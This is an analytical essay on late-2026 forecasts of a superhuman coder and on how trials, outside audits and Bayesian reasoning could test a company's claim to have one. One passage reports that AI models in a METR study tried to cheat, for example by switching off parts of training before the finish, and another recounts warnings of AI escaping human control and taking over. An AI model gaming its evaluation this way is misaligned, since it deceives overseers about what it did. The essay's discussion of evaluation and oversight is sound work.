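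Some of the other methods don't need METR's estimate, but they still rely on evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind its automation levels, and METR considered the staff polls on uplift very weak evidence. A reader who sets aside the redacted evidence has mostly figures the company reported about itself. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried than the sceptic, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

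### Later dates, and different questions

Larger groups of forecasters have generally given later dates, but usually for something harder than automating an AI company's coding. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

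These forecasts are compatible with a superhuman coder (SC) well before 2030, because AI could take over programming years before it matches a good lawyer or surveyor. They also came before METR's report, so they don't show what the same people would say after reading it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | SC | Median 2030 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | AC | Median January 2030 |
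| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC | Median November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

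Forecasters who agree on a milestone, such as SAR, can still disagree about what happens next. One might expect an imminent intelligence explosion and another only a modest speedup. A panel study published by METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The experts thought this was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

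The recent record is some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. But 18 months of progress, much of it on benchmarks, can't show who is right about a milestone that nobody has reached.

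Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks the chance of a SAR in 2027 is under 50%, though "not so far under". Unless companies had acted to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also notes that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates produce very different dates. That is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on a single estimate of the acceleration.

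Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, made the most alarming statements that month. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in a series of talks and an interview with Patel that AI could take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause until security and alignment were much better. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. These aren't forecasts of a superhuman coder, because they depend on further steps, such as AI systems escaping human control. "A reasonable chance" is also too vague to grade. As a board member, Christiano may know things about OpenAI's models that the public doesn't, but readers can't tell how much of his concern is based on such knowledge.

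Mother Jones describes such near-term fears as outliers, even among people who worry about AI takeover. It also notes that this community is small and that Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married to each other. Agreement among several people within a few weeks is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, especially since many were responding to the same report.

### Naam's reply

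In the weeks after METR's report, Naam argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work, and he included the AI Futures Project's latest updates among the forecasts he criticised. The gap he found between benchmarks and real tasks makes the November forecast harder to believe, but it doesn't directly refute it, because the project had by then stopped using time horizons as its main guide.

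He put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents in October at 16 minutes on real research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 hours, on real work. Getting from 16 minutes to 1,000 hours takes 11.9 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the recent rate on METR's tasks, it would reach 1,000 hours in May 2030. To reach that by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every five weeks.

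The required horizon could be much shorter. The bottom of the forecasters' 80% range was one week, which the same 3.6-month rate would reach in December 2028. The 16-minute estimate is also uncertain. But with any of these figures, a SAR in 2027 requires real-world horizons to grow much faster than benchmark horizons are growing now. In 2025 the forecasters justified this acceleration mainly by arguing that long tasks get easier to master once AI can do shorter ones. In 2026 the case depends more on AI speeding up its own development, for which the best evidence is METR's estimate.

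## What evidence would establish the claim, and how far to believe it until then

If a company builds a superhuman coder (SC), the public will probably first hear of it in an announcement about a model that nobody outside the company can use. The definition of an SC is exact enough for an outside group to test the claim, if the company gives the group access. Readers with only the announcement can't test the claim, but they can estimate how much it should change their minds.

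### A test for each condition

| Condition | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All the coding in AI research | A random sample of planned coding work from every research team | A kind of task at which the AI fails more often than the best engineer |
| 30 times the best engineer's speed | Time from assignment to accepted result on comparable tasks | An average well below 30 |
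| 30 agents per research engineer | All the agents at work at the same time | Slower or worse work at full scale |
| 5% of the company's compute | Metered compute, including failed attempts | A larger share |
| Code that still works months later | Blind review of merged code, written by AI and by people | More serious defects in the AI's code |

The definition doesn't mention the last condition, but an AI hasn't really done the coding if engineers later have to redo it.

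The range of tasks is the hardest condition to establish, because a test can cover only a sample. If the AI completes all of n randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 tasks without a failure, testers could rule out a failure rate above about 1%. But if those 300 tasks covered ten kinds of work, with 30 tasks each, testers could rule out only a rate above about 10% for any one kind.

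Speed is easier to measure, but the testers have to decide beforehand how to average it. Suppose the best engineer needs 1 hour for one task and 100 hours for another, and the AI needs 1 minute and 20 hours. The AI is 60 times as fast on the first task and 5 times as fast on the second, for an average of 32.5, which passes. But if the testers compare total time for both tasks, the AI is only about 5 times as fast.

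At a company with 500 research engineers, 15,000 agents share 5% of the compute, so each agent may use 1/300,000 of the company's total. An agent that tries every task 20 times and keeps the best result must fit all 20 attempts within that allowance. Testing a few dozen agents would be enough to check whether they stay within it, but only a full-scale run would reveal problems that arise when thousands of agents change the same code at once.

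To assess code quality, Chan and colleagues propose that companies track random samples of AI-written changes and record how serious each defect was, what kind of human review the change had gone through, and whether the defect was found before or after the code went into use. This would address a problem TechRadar reports at OpenAI, where work that agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. However, existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. Tracking defects is also slow, and if the testers wait three months for bugs to appear, the company may have replaced the model by the time they publish.

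### A sound trial

The company and the testers would first publish the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the result that would count as failure. They would also fix the model version, and the company could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. The testers would then draw tasks at random from the research teams' plans for the coming weeks, before anyone knew who would do them, so the company couldn't choose work that suited its AI.

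The testers would randomly assign each task to engineers without AI, engineers with AI, or AI alone. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing these three groups, with rules set in advance for how people and AI may work together. The engineers without AI provide the standard for speed. If engineers with AI produce clearly better code than AI alone, people still add something, and the AI probably can't yet do all the coding by itself.

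People may choose the experiment and state its goal, because the definition of an SC leaves that work to them. The testers would log any human help after that. Suppose a task takes the best engineer 60 hours and the AI 2 hours, but an engineer then spends 4 hours correcting the AI's work. Counting those corrections reduces the speedup from 30 times to 10 times.

The testers would also count all the costs on both sides, as METR did for its expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors in that study had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so counting only their successes would have understated the cost of human work. The models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The testers would therefore have to read the code, repeat measurements to rule out noise, and publish every failure.

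A few dozen tasks would be enough to detect a 30-fold difference in speed. The trial would need hundreds mainly to cover the full range of coding.

### What makes it hard inside a company

Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the company's best engineers would have to do the work. If they did 100 tasks without AI, at an average of 40 hours each, the work would take 4,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $150 an hour.

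Many engineers would also refuse to work without AI, which *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports as the main problem in METR's second trial. Those who agreed might be out of practice after months of delegating their coding, which would make the AI look faster than it is. They would also be working in a codebase that AI had largely written. The testers could compare these engineers' times with the company's records from before it had capable agents, although those records would cover different tasks.

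Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a list of planned coding tasks reveals a company's research plans. The testers could draw tasks by number without reading the list, and a few of them could check the work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

### Auditing and standard reporting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of leading AI developers, with access to confidential information such as how a company allocates its compute. The proposal covers safety and security claims, so auditors would have to widen it to test coding ability. Two of its rules would be especially useful for judging an SC claim. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of relying only on the company's, and their findings would lapse when the underlying facts changed, for example when a new model replaced the one in the trial.

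The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. An auditor who confirmed a company's SC claim today would therefore probably depend on the company's records of compute and human help.

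Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and company hardware, though they can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish. A favourable report from one of them is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

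On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they wouldn't test a claim about coding. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That would be awkward in an SC trial, because employees are most likely to know how much help an agent really needed. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

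Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. However, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that experts told Reuters this was a concern. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

Auditors also need claims they can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could clearly verify or refute. Most companies' statements about coding have the same weakness. An SC claim that followed the April 2025 definition would avoid it.

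Standard reporting could supply evidence between audits. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, one of which uses software to track how researchers spend their time. This is probably the most useful measure for detecting an SC, since researchers with one would almost stop writing and debugging code themselves. The share of compute a company uses for its own agents might reveal much less, because an SC needs only 5%. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive measures in confidence and possibly combine them into industry-wide figures. Combined figures would protect each company's secrets, but they could also make an SC at one company hard to detect if results at the others were ordinary.

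### How much an announcement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For an announcement (A) of a superhuman coder (SC), it is

P(SC given A) = P(A given SC) × P(SC) / [P(A given SC) × P(SC) + P(A given no SC) × P(no SC)]

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the company has an SC. Suppose also that a company with an SC would announce it 90% of the time, and a company without one would make the same announcement 30% of the time. After the announcement, the probability that the company has an SC is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36, or 25%.

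The announcement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, but the reader began by thinking the claim nine times as likely to be false as true. The announcement therefore raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 1:3. Suppose an outside group then confirms the claim, and that this confirmation is 80% likely if the claim is true and 10% likely if it is false. The odds improve by a factor of 8, to 8:3, which is a probability of about 73%.

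These inputs are assumptions, and the chance of a false announcement matters a lot:

| Chance that a company without an SC announces one | Belief after the announcement | Belief after outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 30% | 25% | 73% |
| 60% | 14% | 57% |

The first row might suit a claim made in a share prospectus, where a false statement has legal consequences, if the claim repeats every condition of the definition. The last row might suit a chief executive's loose use of "superhuman coder" in an interview.

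By the same rule, and with the original numbers, a reader who hears no announcement should lower the 10% to 1.6%. That is probably too low, because a developer has reasons to hide an SC. If a company with an SC would announce it 40% of the time, and a company without one would falsely claim one 10% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 7%.

### Selected evidence and shared sources

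An outside confirmation loses much of its value if the company chooses what the outsider sees. Suppose the company privately tries five tests and gives the outsider only the most favourable one. If each test independently has a 10% chance of confirming a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A true claim would almost certainly pass at least one. The confirmation is then only about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises belief from 25% to 45% instead of 73%. A company could avoid most of this problem by disclosing how many tests it ran and what they showed.

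Several figures from one company can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose it publishes three favourable figures, each 90% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. If their errors were independent, the three figures together would raise a reader's belief in the claim from 10% to 75%. But suppose all three come from the same AI judge, and there is a one-in-five chance that the judge is so biased that it makes every figure favourable whether or not the claim is true. If each figure on its own is as informative as before, and the figures are otherwise independent, all three together raise belief from 10% to only 29%, compared with 25% for one figure alone.

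This is a realistic worry, because Claude models produced the ratings behind several of Anthropic's figures, and a bias the models share could affect all of those figures. News reports of an announcement shouldn't count as extra evidence unless the reporters checked something themselves. Even an outside review that depends on the company's records partly repeats the company's evidence, so the 73% in the earlier example is too high for such a review.

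### Questions for any such claim

A reader can ask these questions in order and stop early if the claim turns out to be about something else.

1. *Which ability?* Belief should rise if the claim covers all the coding in AI research and comes with results for each kind of work. It should fall if the evidence is a contest, a benchmark or a share of code.
2. *Which model?* A fixed version that outsiders will be able to test later is a good sign. Results from several models, or from one that the company has since changed, are a bad one.
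3. *Who measured it?* The best answer is an outside group that chose the tasks and could publish without permission. A staff poll, or a judge that is the company's own model, should lower confidence.
4. *Against which humans?* The comparison should be with the company's best engineers, on code they know. In an OpenAI poll that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That is impressive, but a mid-career engineer is a much lower standard than the best one.
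5. *At what cost?* Belief should rise if the company gives the number of agents and their share of its compute, and counts failed attempts and human help. One brilliant demonstration without a cost says little about whether the company could run thousands of agents.
6. *What did the company withhold?* It is reassuring if outside reviewers say that their conclusions don't depend on anything the public can't see. Belief should fall if most of the important evidence is secret or nobody knows how many tests the company ran.
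7. *What would show the claim to be false?* Belief should rise if the company named a failing result before the trial and published its failures. If it can't name one, the announcement tells the reader very little.

### What outsiders can see without access

Outsiders can best check the claim once the company releases the model, because they can then test it themselves. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies use something like 10,000 times more compute on their AI than outsiders do, and can therefore achieve much more with the same models. But the definition of an SC limits this advantage for a single agent. If a company with 500 research engineers spends $80 billion a year on compute, each agent's allowance is about $267,000 a year, or $30 an hour. An outsider could afford that for a short test. If the model repeatedly failed at some kind of research coding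 on that budget, that would be strong evidence against the claim, as long as it was the same version the company made the claim about. Success would be weaker evidence for the claim, since outsiders can't test the model on the company's own projects.

The quality of the company's other releases is less useful evidence. An SC might help it ship more software with fewer bugs, but new features also depend on testing and management, and the company might use the SC only for research. A better public model could also result from more training compute. Capability indices can also miss progress in coding. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on advanced mathematics at the high end. A model could therefore improve sharply at coding but rise less on Epoch AI's index, which is the one outsiders usually follow.

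Hiring is a weak sign because a company with an SC might need fewer engineers, or it might want more people to choose experiments and check results. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could rise. Suppose a company with an SC has a 20% chance of freezing engineer hiring, and a company without one has a 10% chance. If we initially thought there was a 25% chance that a company had an SC, a freeze would raise that to 40%, and continued hiring would lower it only to 23%. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Information described a line of young AI PhDs at OpenAI's conference booth and suggested that human internships at the company would be scarce, but this doesn't show how many engineers OpenAI still needs.

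Prices are even weaker evidence. A sharp fall in the price of coding agents could mean that they have become much cheaper to run, which an SC would require, but it could equally mean that a company is selling at a loss to win customers. A high price could reflect strong demand or a shortage of chips. The company also doesn't publish a price for an internal model.

The lag between internal and public models shows how old the public evidence may be. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in early November, according to The Indian Express. A company might delay a release for a long time to keep a superhuman coder for itself, but it might also do so because the model is too expensive to offer to customers or too dangerous to release, or because it already has a better one. Outsiders often learn the length of the delay only when the company or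 an evaluator discloses when training ended, so the delay rarely provides early warning.
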